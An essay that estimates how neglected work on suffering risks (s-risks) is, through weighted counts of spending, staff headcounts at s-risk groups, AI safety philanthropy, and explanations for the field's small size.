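People also disagree about what would happen without alignment researchers. In a forum discussion titled *Why does any particular AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?*, one participant, who disclosed a conflict of interest, compared alignment to throwing a dart. The bullseye is a good future, and some other parts of the board are s-risks. A dart that misses the board produces an AI with no interest in minds, and probably little suffering. If developers would otherwise miss the board, better aim could make s-risks more likely. The participant thinks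 developers will hit the board even without alignment researchers, because every developer wants an AI that does roughly what they ask. In that case, the participant argues, better aim brings the dart closer to the bullseye.

The person who started the discussion wasn't convinced. A partly aligned AI might become more interested in creating conscious minds as its values got closer to human ones, so the danger could rise for much of the way to full alignment. AI safety work also makes extinction less likely, and people who survive may cause s-risks in other ways.

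Gloor agrees that companies would still try to align their AI if altruistic researchers stopped, and finds it hard to say whether more alignment work raises or lowers s-risks. Either way, he expects the effect to be smaller than that of work aimed at s-risks. This supports giving general alignment research a small weight, from a range that includes zero. Some projects could deserve much more weight, such as checking what an AI would do after a sign error or designing goals that stay harmless when something goes wrong.

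### A weighting procedure

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* uses a similar method to estimate how much academics contribute to AI safety while working on neighbouring subjects. The essay starts with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. It multiplies this by the share of their work that might help to control very advanced AI, then reduces the result by 80% because most of these academics aren't trying to solve that problem.

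For example, if 1% of the work of 90,000 researchers were relevant, it would equal the work of 900 people, or 180 after the discount. By comparison, the essay counted 94 people who had posted since late 2018 on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. Of these, 37 worked on alignment full-time. A tiny share of a huge field can therefore outweigh a small field, which makes the result very sensitive to the discount. One commenter thought the discount should be well above 80%. Another could imagine that work loses anywhere from 10% to 98% of its usefulness when it isn't aimed at the problem.

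For s-risks, the procedure has four steps:

1. List the groups and projects that might reduce s-risks, with what each spends in a year. Enter each dollar once, where someone finally spends it, so that a grant doesn't appear under both the funder and the recipient.
2. Assign each item the share of its effect that bears on s-risks, as a low and a high figure. A share of 20% means that $5 spent there reduces s-risks about as much as $1 spent by a group with no other aim.
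3. Multiply spending by share.
4. Add up the low figures and the high figures, and report both totals.

All the figures in this example are invented.

| Work | Yearly spending | Share | Weighted spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups whose stated aim is to reduce s-risks | $4 million | 100% | $4 million |
| Cooperative AI and multi-agent safety | $20 million | 10–40% | $2–8 million |
| Digital minds and AI welfare | $10 million | 5–30% | $0.5–3 million |
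| Malevolent or fanatical actors | $5 million | 10–40% | $0.5–2 million |
| General alignment research | $200 million | 0–5% | $0–10 million |
| Total | $239 million | | $7–27 million |

The narrow count is $4 million and the broad count is $7 million to $27 million. General alignment research accounts for half the width of that range. If as much as 10% of it could plausibly count as work on s-risks, instead of 5%, the upper total would be $37 million. The best first step towards a better estimate is therefore to split the alignment budget into projects and weigh each one separately. The two ends of the range also assume that every judgement is wrong in the same direction, so the true figure probably lies between them.

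Alignment research might increase s-risks. Any such harm belongs in the estimate of scale, because it makes the problem larger. It shouldn't be counted as a negative share of the work, because the count is meant to show how many opportunities other people have taken, and harmful work doesn't make those opportunities available again.

The example also shows how far 80,000 Hours has to lower its tractability score to make up for leaving out indirect work. Suppose the true total is $27 million and returns are logarithmic. Doubling the narrow field from $4 million to $8 million raises the total to only $31 million, which achieves about a fifth as much as doubling the total would. If the true total is $7 million, doubling the narrow field achieves about two thirds as much.

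For a small donation, the narrow count with reduced tractability and the broad count with ordinary tractability give the same answer. A donor who combines the narrow count with ordinary tractability overstates the value of the next dollar by up to nearly seven times. Combining the broad count with reduced tractability is also wrong, because it counts the same work twice. Oesterheld warns against this sort of double-counting.

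Adding everything together also assumes that one kind of work can replace another. Readers commenting on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* pointed out that this assumption is often wrong. A method's lack of funding matters little if another method does the same job, but if both are necessary, the gap remains serious however much money the other has. For s-risks, $27 million of weighted spending could still leave an essential piece of work with nobody working on it, so it helps to publish the list along with the total.

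### Past, present and future resources

The table covers a single year. Total past spending is a better guide to which easy results people have already found, and present spending shows how many people are available to do or supervise more work. A donor cannot tell from either figure whether somebody else will do the same work later.

80,000 Hours has defined neglectedness in more than one way. Its framework counts the people and dollars "currently" going to a problem, while its article *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver of your impact* refers to how much effort others will invest. Feng treats future effort as a separate justification for considering neglectedness, since a donor's contribution is less likely to duplicate other people's work if few others will work on the problem later.

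Suppose a field has spent $10 million so far and others will add $50 million over the next decade. If returns are logarithmic and timing doesn't matter, a dollar given today adds to an eventual total of $60 million, so it does only a sixth as much good as past spending suggests. The donor may pay for an easy discovery, but a later researcher would have made it anyway and will now work on something harder.

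Timing often matters for s-risks. DiGiovanni argues that the first AI able to defeat its competitors and protect its own goals could set the world's course for a very long time. Much of the research on how to shape such an AI would be useless if it came afterwards. If $40 million of the expected $50 million would arrive too late, the relevant total, including past spending, is $20 million, and a dollar today is worth half, rather than a sixth, of what past spending alone would suggest.

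Future resources are hard to predict. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* suggests that academics could eventually do far more AI safety research than the dedicated groups, in which case current figures would overstate how neglected the field is. If AI systems take over much of the research, budgets will also be a worse measure of how much work gets done. Grants from the announced $10 million multi-agent safety fund run for one or two years, so counting the full amount as 2026 spending would overstate that year's total.

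### Counting too little and counting too much

In the example, counting only people who use the word "s-risk" gives $4 million. This method is mistaken because the total can change when the work doesn't. DiGiovanni names conflict between AI systems as a focus of both the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Cooperative AI Foundation, but a researcher who moved from the Center to the Foundation and continued the same project would disappear from the count. So would a group that removed "s-risk" from its website because the term was unfamiliar.

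The opposite mistake is to count everything that might help at full value, which gives $239 million. Most of that total comes from people who would do the same work if s-risks were impossible, and whose work nobody can connect to a particular s-risk, which suggests the count is too broad. One commenter on the academic essay noted that it would be odd to call animal welfare well funded because many academics study animals, even though some of their findings are relevant to it. 80,000 Hours likewise considers only some of the work it recommends on AI catastrophes directly relevant to s-risks.

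### Neglected compared with what?

Even a careful count can't show that a cause is neglected without a comparison. *Everything is neglected* argues that a suitable comparison can make almost any cause look underfunded. Campaigners can compare a cause's budget with the amount needed to solve the whole problem, which nearly every charitable cause falls short of, or with a larger budget elsewhere. Most charitable budgets look small next to the $15 billion a year that Americans spend on ice cream. Clean energy looks underfunded compared with universities but very well funded compared with work on farmed animals.

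The essay recommends comparing s-risk work only with the options a donor is really considering, described as specifically as possible. Someone could make s-risks look neglected by comparing their budget with what companies spend on building AI, but no donor is choosing between an s-risk charity and a new data centre. A donor who would otherwise support an AI safety group should compare s-risk work with that group's kind of research, and one who would otherwise support farmed animals should compare it with farmed animal work.

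The essay also suggests looking at beings at the edge of a donor's moral concern, since most other people probably leave them out. Its example is shrimp, and for many donors digital minds would be in a similar place. A commenter adds that donors may hesitate for different reasons. Someone who doesn't know whether shrimp can feel might want to fund research on that first, while someone who is sure they can, but doesn't know how much their suffering should count, has a moral question to settle.

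When s-risks are compared with another cause, work on both should be counted by the same rule. A commenter on the academic essay pointed out that almost every cause benefits from work done for other reasons, though the effect is probably larger for causes that look very small. Comparing a narrow count for s-risks with a broad count for AI safety would therefore exaggerate the difference. Another commenter, on *Everything is neglected*, would prefer that people drop the word "neglected" and say directly that $10,000 would do more good in one place than another.

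## Counting the people and the money

Anyone can do the narrow count by hand from staff pages and charity accounts, because so few organisations state that their aim is to reduce s-risks. The broad count needs more care, because the same dollar can pass through two or three groups and appear in each group's accounts.

### People working explicitly on s-risks

The usual headcount comes from 80,000 Hours, which estimated in its September 2022 profile of s-risks that fewer than 50 people worldwide work on them. That figure is now four years old. The profile introduces it with "we think" and gives no method, so readers can't tell whether it includes part-timers, students or office staff. It is also only an upper bound, so the actual number could have been 12 or 49.

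In November 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page listed nine staff. Two do conceptual research, for instance on how AI systems might bargain without conflict, four run experiments on language models, and three manage the organisation, its operations and its community of researchers. Four research affiliates also work with the Center, though it doesn't state their hours, and eight summer fellows joined it in 2026. If the 2026 fellows stayed for two months, as those in 2024 did, together they did about as much work as 1.3 people would do in a year.

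The other main group, the Center for Reducing Suffering, is smaller. In July 2026 its *Team* page listed seven people and two advisers. The seven included a doctoral student, a communications consultant and someone who works part-time on particular texts. After the Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) described its budget in a post for donors, a reader asked how that budget could cover seven people. A co-founder replied that many of them were part-time and that the seven came to about five full-time equivalents (FTEs). One or two of the names have changed since that reply.

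Together the two groups have 16 people, or about 14 full-time equivalents if everyone at the Center on Long-Term Risk works full-time. Affiliates and fellows bring the total to 28. Trustees and advisers shouldn't be counted, partly because some of them would appear twice. For example, Tobias Baumann, who wrote the typology of s-risks, works for the Center for Reducing Suffering and is a trustee of the Center on Long-Term Risk, and Brian Tomasik advises both.

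The ceiling of 50 therefore looks safe. 80,000 Hours names only these two as key organisations in the field. The ceiling would be wrong today only if at least 34 other people were working explicitly on s-risks in universities, in AI companies or on their own. Some do, including a few independent researchers whom the Center on Long-Term Risk supports with grants, but 34 is twice the staff of both groups combined. A working range of 15 to 30 FTEs seems fair. The lower end is based on named people, and the upper end on a guess that about as many people work on s-risks outside the two groups as inside them.

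Four people joined the Center for Reducing Suffering's team of three in 2025, while the Center on Long-Term Risk seems to have shrunk. *CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK*, an entry on the British charity data website Open Charities, lists 15 employees in 2022, 13 in 2023 and 17 in 2024, and the group's staff page now lists nine. The comparison is rough, because the yearly figures are averages and may include people on short contracts. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024) shows staff costs falling from £937,419 in 2023 to £856,649 in 2024 while the average headcount rose by four, so the additional people were probably junior or temporary.

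Still, the Center on Long-Term Risk lost experienced staff. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reports that the executive director stepped down in January 2025, the research director left in August, and departures had forced the Center to cut back its community-building work. The Center also hired one of that summer's fellows, who is no longer on the staff page. In a field with 14 known FTEs, losing two full-time staff is a loss of one-seventh.

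The Center currently has nine staff and four affiliates, but its summer fellowship took 65 people between 2020 and 2026. Three of the staff, including the managing director, and two of the affiliates are former fellows. The narrow count includes the other 60 only if they still work explicitly on s-risks, and leaves out those who don't, even if what they learned influences their work on AI safety elsewhere.

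### Headcounts in neighbouring fields

Birnbaum (2026) estimates in *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds* that fewer than 50 people work full-time on digital minds. This matches the estimate for s-risks and has the same weakness, since Birnbaum gives no method and claims only medium confidence for the essay as a whole. About 150 people attended a conference on AI consciousness and welfare run by Eleos AI, a research group, but Birnbaum thinks far fewer work on the subject full-time. For insect welfare, Birnbaum repeats someone else's figure of 10 to 15 full-time workers without vouching for it.

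A workforce of a few dozen people is not unusual for a cause on the edge of most people's moral concern. A donor drawn to s-risks because so few people work on them could consider at least two other fields for the same reason, and the three may share staff. For example, someone whose concern about s-risks led them to study whether AI systems can suffer could appear in both counts of "fewer than 50".

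The AI safety field is much larger. A count from September 2025 gives about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff, with about 620 at 68 technical research organisations and 489 at 45 organisations working on policy, governance or advocacy. The compiler searched the web for organisations with help from an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many staff each had. Where only part of an organisation seemed to work on AI safety, the compiler guessed the fraction.

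This method counts only people at known AI safety organisations, so it misses academics and company researchers who do relevant work under another name. One reader, who worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, pointed out that the list left out many Chinese groups and gave the center ten technical FTEs when it had about 18.

The list also overcounts some groups. It gives 25 FTEs to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but someone who works there thought only about a quarter were relevant to the risks from very advanced AI. Apart Research, a group that trains new researchers, is on the technical list twice, once with ten FTEs and once with 40. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, is on both the technical and the non-technical list.

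The entries closest to s-risks are among the least reliable. The Center on Long-Term Risk is listed with five FTEs, though it averaged 17 staff in 2024 and has nine now. The Center for Reducing Suffering and the Cooperative AI Foundation are missing. The multi-agent alignment category contains a university group with eight FTEs and a company with three. An estimate of the s-risk share of AI safety based on this list would be wrong.

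Birnbaum thinks AI safety "probably" has a few thousand full-time researchers, which is two or three times the organisation-by-organisation count. Both figures could be right if Birnbaum includes people at companies and universities whom the count leaves out. If AI safety has 1,100 FTEs and s-risks have 15 to 30, about 35 to 75 people work on AI safety for each person working on s-risks. If AI safety has 3,000, the ratio is 100 to 200 for each person.

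The gap between AI safety and s-risk staffing has widened. The same compiler estimated that AI safety had 400 FTEs in 2022, at least eight times the number working on s-risks if 80,000 Hours was right that there were at most 50 that year. By 2025 the multiple was at least 22, assuming that limit still held. The AI safety workforce nearly tripled in those three years, and the largest s-risk organisation did not grow nearly as fast.

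### What the two s-risk groups spend

The Center on Long-Term Risk spent £1.72 million in 2022, £2.01 million in 2023 and £2.36 million in 2024, according to *Financial history CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK*, published by the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. On its *Transparency* page, the group reports no expenses for 2013, when volunteers did the work, and $28,422 for 2014. It spent about 100 times as much in 2024 as in 2014.

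Part of the rise since 2022 may reflect a change in which charity paid the Center's costs. The Center began as a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity that went on paying some of its costs directly. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Budget* for 2023 leaves those costs out. The Center says a funding shortfall made its 2023 budget significantly smaller than the previous year's, yet the British charity spent more in 2023 than in 2022. A shift of costs from the Swiss charity to the British one would explain this. So would underspending in 2022, when the British charity spent only £1.72 million, compared with the £2.10 million in the Center's *Budget*.

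The fall after 2024 is also misleading. In 2024 the Center spent more on its office (about £994,000) than on its staff (£856,649). Rent and maintenance cost £602,134. Because the Center was about to leave the building, it also set aside £115,000 for repairs it owed the landlord and wrote down about £277,000 of building work and furniture.

Excluding premises, grants and depreciation, the Center on Long-Term Risk spent £1.22 million in 2024 and planned to spend £1.34 million in 2025. Planned spending on staff rose slightly, to £879,816. The total in the Center's *2025 Budget*, £1.50 million, is more than a third below the 2024 total, but the Center was not planning to do less research. The 2025 total leaves out depreciation and the Center's grant fund, and it includes only £153,365 for premises because the Center had found a cheaper office.

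The choice of figure matters even within one year. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Budget* for 2024 gives a median forecast of £2.26 million and a higher budget of £2.97 million, both before grants. The Center actually spent £2.22 million before grants, so the median was nearly right and the higher figure was a third too large. Income can mislead even more. In 2022 the Center took in £3.38 million, almost twice what it spent, and kept the rest in reserve. Spending is the better measure of effort because it excludes money that hasn't yet paid for any work.

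The Center for Reducing Suffering says its yearly budget has usually been around $125,000, and it expected at least $200,000 for 2026 after four people joined. In 2023 it spent £110,760, which is consistent with its usual budget, and nine tenths of that went to salaries. According to its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025), individual donors provide all of its money.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's budget understates how much work it does. It has about a third of the two groups' full-time-equivalent staff but less than a tenth of their money. A co-founder said that he didn't need a regular salary and that the group's pay was generally moderate.

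Adding the two budgets requires converting the Center on Long-Term Risk's from pounds to dollars. The group also published its 2024 budget in dollars, at a rate of about $1.26 to the pound, which puts its spending that year at about $3.0 million. Its 2025 budget comes to about $2.0 million at $1.33 to the pound, the rate the Center for Reducing Suffering used in its 2025 appeal. Adding $125,000 for the Center for Reducing Suffering brings the narrow count to about $3.1 million for 2024 and $2.1 million for 2025.

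Both totals omit independent researchers funded from elsewhere and academics paid by their universities. If the field had 30 FTEs, and the uncounted half cost as much per person as the counted half, the total for 2025 would be a little over $4 million. Cumulative spending is also relevant because research results last. The British charity alone spent £6.1 million from 2022 to 2024.

### Money for work that overlaps with s-risks

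Related work receives a good deal more money, but it is easy to count some of it twice. Macroscopic Ventures has given grants to both the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Cooperative AI Foundation. The foundation has helped fund research at the Center into training that might make AI models spiteful, and the Center makes grants to independent researchers. The same dollar could pass from Macroscopic to the foundation, then to the Center, then to a researcher, and appear in four sets of figures.

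Macroscopic's grants are the largest item, at about $30 million in 2025 according to the EA Forum entry. Macroscopic's profile on Idealist, a website for nonprofit jobs, lists up to $100 million a year, but this includes investments as well as grants. People sometimes quote it as if it were all donations. Whether an investment does anything about s-risks depends on the company. Macroscopic's past investments include two early funding rounds of Anthropic, the AI developer.

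The $100 million is an upper limit for all of Macroscopic's work, including animal welfare and several kinds of AI policy, so it isn't an estimate of spending on s-risks. It does suggest that the group's grants will grow.

The overlap between Macroscopic's grants and the Center on Long-Term Risk's funding can't be large. For 2025, the Center expected £1.97 million (about $2.6 million) in donations and grants from all sources, and its institutional funders also include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Even if Macroscopic had provided all $2.6 million, at least $27 million of its grants would have gone to other groups.

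For digital minds the sums are smaller and less certain. According to the Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital Minds in 2025*, the Digital Sentience Consortium issued the first large-scale call for funding applications on AI consciousness, sentience and moral status. Its members are Macroscopic, The Navigation Fund and Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors. The review gives no total for the call, and any total would partly overlap with Macroscopic's $30 million.

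Birnbaum estimates that all funding for digital minds is "probably in the low millions". Such an estimate depends heavily on how endowments are counted. In May 2024 the Mind, Ethics, and Policy programme at New York University announced a $6 million endowment. Counting the full amount in that year could double the field's budget. But a university spends only the returns on an endowment, so at a 4% annual payout it would add $240,000 a year.

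The Astera Institute, a science funder, plans to spend more than $600 million over the next decade on how the brain produces conscious experience and intelligent behaviour. This research might one day help people judge whether an AI can suffer, but its purpose is to explain the brain, so it should get almost no weight in a count of work on s-risks. Counting it all as work on digital minds would add around $60 million a year to that field's budget, and digital minds would then hardly look neglected.

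Laws and policies are another measure of attention. The newsletter cites a report by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which found that, of 24 kinds of AI risk, governance documents cover AI welfare least. Funding may change sooner. Macroscopic expects to expand its grants considerably, and Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient Giving's grants, now appears willing to support work on digital minds.

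The $10 million multi-agent safety fund run by the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners offers grants of up to $300,000, and larger ones of up to $1 million. It might pay for ten large projects or more than 30 small ones. The funders expected to choose among applicants in autumn 2026, so researchers will do most of the work in 2027 and 2028. If every grant lasts two years, the fund will spend about $5 million a year, and none of that belongs in a total for 2025.

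### Total giving to AI safety

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) uses $220 million as the amount philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2025. Birnbaum's "few hundred million" is vaguer but compatible. The $220 million figure also fits the headcount fairly well. Divided among 1,100 FTEs, it comes to $200,000 each, compared with the Center on Long-Term Risk's spending of about $175,000 per employee in 2024. The comparison is rough because the headcount includes some people paid by companies and governments, while the $220 million covers only philanthropy.

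PierreChuzeville modeled how much money could reach the field as the owners of two AI companies become able to give away their wealth. In the central case, yearly funding rises to $410 million in 2027, jumps to $6.84 billion in 2028, and stays about level until 2035. About $3.68 billion a year would come from Anthropic's founders and $3.17 billion from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI.

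The model starts with the value of the shares, then estimates how much the owners can sell, how much of that they give away each year, and what fraction goes to AI safety in a strict sense. PierreChuzeville calls the result a scenario, not a forecast. Nearly all of the jump depends on both groups being able to sell their shares in 2028. Small changes in the inputs also change the result a lot. If Anthropic's founders together owned one percentage point more of the company, yearly giving would rise by about $326 million, one and a half times the whole field's funding in 2025.

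Money on this scale would arrive faster than the field could use it. In the model, organisations could responsibly spend only $920 million in 2028, about four times the 2025 level, and about $20 billion in unspent money would build up by 2032. The field could use the full yearly amount from 2033.

The model's near-term figures may already be too low. By its own count, Longview had directed $89 million towards reducing AI risk by the end of 2025 and $266 million by June 2026. The increase of $177 million in half a year, from one adviser's clients and funds, is four fifths of the model's figure for all philanthropists in 2025. Coefficient Giving is also on course to more than double its AI safety grants in 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation has started to give. Total giving seems likely to exceed $410 million in 2026, a year earlier than in the model.

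### The ratio to AI safety

| What | Figure | Year | Source | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People working explicitly on s-risks | fewer than 50 | 2022 | 80,000 Hours | Low: no method, though staff pages are consistent with it |
| Center on Long-Term Risk, staff | 9 | 2026 | Center on Long-Term Risk | High for names; hours unknown |
| Center for Reducing Suffering, team | 7 people, about 5 FTEs | 2025–26 | Center for Reducing Suffering | Fairly high; FTEs from a co-founder |
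| Full-time workers on digital minds | fewer than 50 | 2026 | Birnbaum | Low: no method |
| AI safety workers | about 1,100 FTEs | 2025 | Count of 113 organisations | Medium: probably too low |
| Center on Long-Term Risk, spending | £1.72m, £2.01m, £2.36m | 2022, 2023, 2024 | Charity Commission | High; the Swiss charity paid some further costs |
| Center on Long-Term Risk, budget | £1.50m (about $2.0m) | 2025 | Center on Long-Term Risk | Medium: a plan, without grants or depreciation |
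| Center for Reducing Suffering, budget | about $125,000; at least $200,000 | to 2025; 2026 | Center for Reducing Suffering | Medium: rounded, and a forecast for 2026 |
| Macroscopic Ventures, grants | about $30m | 2025 | EA Forum | Medium: second-hand, several causes |
| Macroscopic Ventures, grants and investments | up to $100m a year | 2026 | Macroscopic's profile | Low as a guide to s-risk spending |
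| Funding for digital minds | low millions of dollars | 2026 | Birnbaum | Low: overlaps with Macroscopic |
| Multi-agent safety fund | $10m in total | mostly 2027–28 | Cooperative AI Foundation | High for the total; yearly spending unknown |
| Philanthropy for AI safety | $220m | 2025 | PierreChuzeville | Medium: agrees with Birnbaum's rough figure |
| Philanthropy for AI safety, modelled | $410m; $6.84bn | 2027; 2028 | PierreChuzeville | Low: depends on share sales |

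On the narrow count, s-risk groups had about $2.1 million in 2025 and AI safety had $220 million, a ratio of roughly 1 to 100. Using the higher 2024 spending, which included large office costs, the ratio would be about 1 to 70. The ratio of people, counting only the same two groups' 14 full-time-equivalent staff, is about 1 to 80. The 2025 money ratio is somewhat more lopsided than the ratio of people because the Center for Reducing Suffering does much of its work cheaply.

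The broad count needs weights, and any weights are debatable. The invented example used shares from 5% to 40% for conflict, malevolent actors and digital minds. If the same range of Macroscopic's other $27 million bears on s-risks, that adds between $1.4 million and $11 million to the narrow count. Subtracting Macroscopic's $30 million from the AI safety total, to avoid counting it twice, leaves $190 million. If up to 5% of this reduces s-risks, it adds up to $9.5 million more.

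The broad total for 2025 is then between $3.5 million and about $23 million, or about $1.60 to $10 for every $100 spent on AI safety. The range omits whatever other funders gave to cooperative AI, digital minds and security against malevolent actors, so the upper end could be somewhat higher. Donors could narrow the range more by learning what each of Macroscopic's grants was for than by improving any other figure in the table.

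The two fields overlap in both ratios. The list of AI safety organisations includes the Center on Long-Term Risk, and most of Macroscopic's grants would normally count as AI safety too, so both ratios are closer to comparing a part with the whole. The broad ratio also uses an inclusive count of s-risk work but a count of AI safety that leaves out companies and governments. An equally inclusive count of AI safety would make the s-risk share smaller.

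The new wealth could change these ratios even if funding for the two s-risk groups stayed the same. If AI safety groups spent $920 million in 2028 and the s-risk groups still had $2.1 million, the narrow ratio would fall to about 1 to 440. With the full $6.84 billion as the comparison, it would be about 1 to 3,300. The amount of s-risk work on the broad count would rise, however, since even 1% of $920 million is more than four times the present narrow total. Macroscopic, the biggest source of grants close to s-risks, might also have more to give if it still owns the Anthropic shares it bought in those early rounds, since it would gain from the same sales that enriched Anthropic's founders.

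## Finding out why so few people work on s-risks

A small field points to an opportunity only if it is small for reasons unrelated to whether the work matters or can succeed. A headcount alone doesn't show why the field is small, since it would be the same whether people were too squeamish to start good projects or had looked for good projects and found none.

The reason so few people work on s-risks also affects what a donor should fund. If people don't know about the problem, publicity can inform them, and other funders may then take over. Publicity helps much less if people understand the problem but don't care about its likely victims, so the few donors who do care would have to keep funding the work.

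### Few people may give suffering extra weight

One explanation is that only people with unusual moral views put s-risks first. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session with Baumann on the EA Forum, a reader described commenters who thought no amount of happiness could make up for a tiny chance of one minute in lava. The reader found this "extremely strange" and asked whether prioritising s-risks requires such views. If so, the field is small for a reason unrelated to tractability, but an extra dollar looks especially valuable only to donors who share those views.

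Surveys suggest that the public gives suffering some extra weight. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 people. Participants considered a population good overall only if it had more happy than unhappy people, but they also thought it good to create new happy people. Stricter views, which give happiness no weight, seem rare. In a survey by the economist Dean Spears, which the paper cites, only 15% of people thought a future child's suffering was relevant to the parents' decision but its happiness was not. Althaus, who co-wrote the 2016 argument for working on s-risks, was then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, though the 2022 paper's three other authors worked at universities.

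The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* draws a stronger conclusion from the same research: preventing the worst futures has more popular support than creating a huge happy population. In one experiment, Americans preferred a civilisation of 10,000 happy people to one of 1,000, but on average they preferred one billion to ten billion. When the people were unhappy, participants always preferred the smaller number, and more strongly as the numbers grew. In a pilot study, 172 people wanted about 100 happy people for each unhappy one before they would create a new world. The essay also cites a 2017 Future of Life Institute survey of 14,866 people, in which about a third ranked "minimizing suffering" first among aims for a future civilisation.

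None of the participants had to give anything up, and worries about overcrowding may have influenced some answers, although the researchers told them to assume no overcrowding. More importantly, the public doesn't staff this field, and much of the debate about s-risks takes place within effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good.

Pedersen and Moss, in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, analyse about 1,850 responses from effective altruists. AI risks tied for first place with global health, and 35% of respondents called AI a top priority. The results include no separate rating for s-risks. Respondents split into two camps over whether effects on the very long-term future matter most, and on average they were mildly sceptical that most of the future's expected value lies in digital minds or other non-biological beings. *Key takeaways from our EA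 and alignment research surveys*, based on about 375 people, reports similar results. The effective altruists it surveyed expected their community to favour longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future, but their own answers were spread fairly evenly and leaned slightly against it. Some readers disputed this interpretation.

Most s-risks lie in the far future, and many involve digital minds. Either feature can put off someone who cares a great deal about suffering, so values alone could explain the size of the field. If one in 20 AI safety workers held strongly suffering-focused views, and half of those worked on s-risks, there would be one s-risk worker for every 40 people in AI safety, which is within the range of 35 to 75 from the headcounts. The one in 20 is invented, because nobody seems to have measured the real share.

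The usual reply is that s-risks matter on many moral views. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that people who are unsure which view is right imagine a parliament in which each view has seats in proportion to its plausibility. Suffering-focused views would get a good number of seats, and s-risks would get significant resources. This argument about how people should decide, together with the survey evidence about what they already think, supports giving s-risks a share of the budget. But they don't show that an extra dollar spent on s-risks does more good than one spent on extinction risks, which also matter on many moral views.

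### The subject is distressing, and donors may prefer hope

The same essay attributes much of the neglect to psychology. People avoid thinking about horrific possibilities, but anyone who works on s-risks has to do so regularly, which the essay warns may lead to depression. Working to prevent extinction is grim too, but it offers the hope of a wonderful future and a personal motive, since extinction would kill the researchers and their families. The victims of an s-risk may be distant and strange, perhaps not even biological, which makes it harder to feel for them.

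If this is right, it is good news for a donor, because squeamishness has no bearing on whether the work can succeed. But the best use of a donation depends on who is squeamish. If other donors are, good applications are going unfunded. If researchers are, there may be too few people to hire with extra money, and a donor might do better to pay for recruitment.

The evidence is indirect. The essay cites work by Tali Sharot and colleagues on optimism bias, the tendency to overestimate the chance of good events and underestimate the chance of bad ones. That finding is about people in general. Nobody seems to have tested whether this bias affects which causes people choose, or asked those who left s-risk research whether they left because of distress.

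Comparisons with other fields count against distress as the main cause. AI safety is largely about preventing human extinction, and its workforce nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025. Self-interest could explain that growth, but not the growing interest in digital minds. According to *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution*, an issue of the Digital Minds Newsletter, three research training programmes (the Future Impact Group, MATS and SPAR) ran fellowships or mentoring on digital sentience in early 2026. The possible victims in that field are as strange as those of s-risks, and much of the research concerns whether they suffer. Birnbaum thinks digital minds are gaining status and "perceived coolness", which insect welfare is unlikely to get. A field's status may therefore matter more than how distressing it is.

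A commenter in *Discussion Thread*, a March 2025 debate on the EA Forum, observed that many very rich people worry about extinction and inferred that s-risks are more neglected. This argument doesn't show that donors find s-risks too depressing. At least some are willing to fund work on them, since several large institutional funders have supported the Center on Long-Term Risk. A list of good proposals that funders had rejected would be much better evidence, but none of the s-risk groups or their funders seems to have published one.

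The 2016 essay also gives ignorance as a reason, since few people at the time had heard how vast suffering might come about. Ignorance explains less now, because 80,000 Hours, which many people consult when choosing a career, has had a profile on s-risks since 2022. The largest group in the field has nevertheless shrunk since then.

### The dispute over how likely s-risks are

A more worrying explanation is that outcomes worse than extinction may be much less likely than extinction itself, as 80,000 Hours thinks. It suggests in its profile that people may have strong incentives to prevent such outcomes, and that agents in general seek happiness and avoid suffering. But it also notes that a surviving humanity will probably settle space, that advanced technology would give anyone who wanted to cause suffering the means to do so, and that slavery and factory farming are precedents. It gives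 no numbers and says there has been too little research to know.

This dispute is partly about definitions. According to the profile, the future will very likely contain some suffering, potentially far more than has existed so far, but it is unlikely to be so bad that extinction would have been better. The second judgement depends partly on values.

*Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* distinguishes two numbers. The N-ratio is how many units of happiness a person thinks it takes to make up for one unit of suffering. The E-ratio is how much suffering that person expects the future to contain for each unit of happiness. Multiplying them gives the weight of expected suffering relative to expected happiness, and a result above one means the person expects the future to be bad on balance.

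Suppose someone's N-ratio is 100, as in the pilot study. If they expect one unit of suffering for every million units of happiness, multiplying that ratio by 100 gives 0.0001, and the future looks overwhelmingly good. If they expect one unit for every ten, the result is 10, and an empty universe looks better. Someone who also expects one for every ten but has an N-ratio of one gets 0.1 and would want humanity to survive. These people would give very different answers if asked how likely a future worse than extinction is, because their forecasts or their values differ.

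The forecast of a million to one comes from notable effective altruists, who gave it in private, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk. The Center's essay calls it overconfident, because such an extreme ratio would need an enormous amount of evidence and nobody has a reliable model of the far future. This objection is fair and supports a less extreme ratio, but it doesn't establish which one. The essay also accepts that expected happiness exceeds expected suffering, "plausibly" by quite a bit, if equally intense happiness and suffering count equally.

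The essay's other main argument is that s-risks could come about in many ways. Each scenario may be improbable, but the chance that at least one occurs may be fairly high, and psychologists have found that people underestimate chances of this kind. With ten independent scenarios that each have a 1% chance, the chance of at least one occurring is nearly 10%. It would be lower if the scenarios shared a requirement. If all ten needed AI systems that can suffer, and the chance of such systems ever existing were 5%, the combined chance couldn't exceed 5%. There are also many ways for things to go well, and the essay says that the processes that might cause suffering could also produce happiness by accident.

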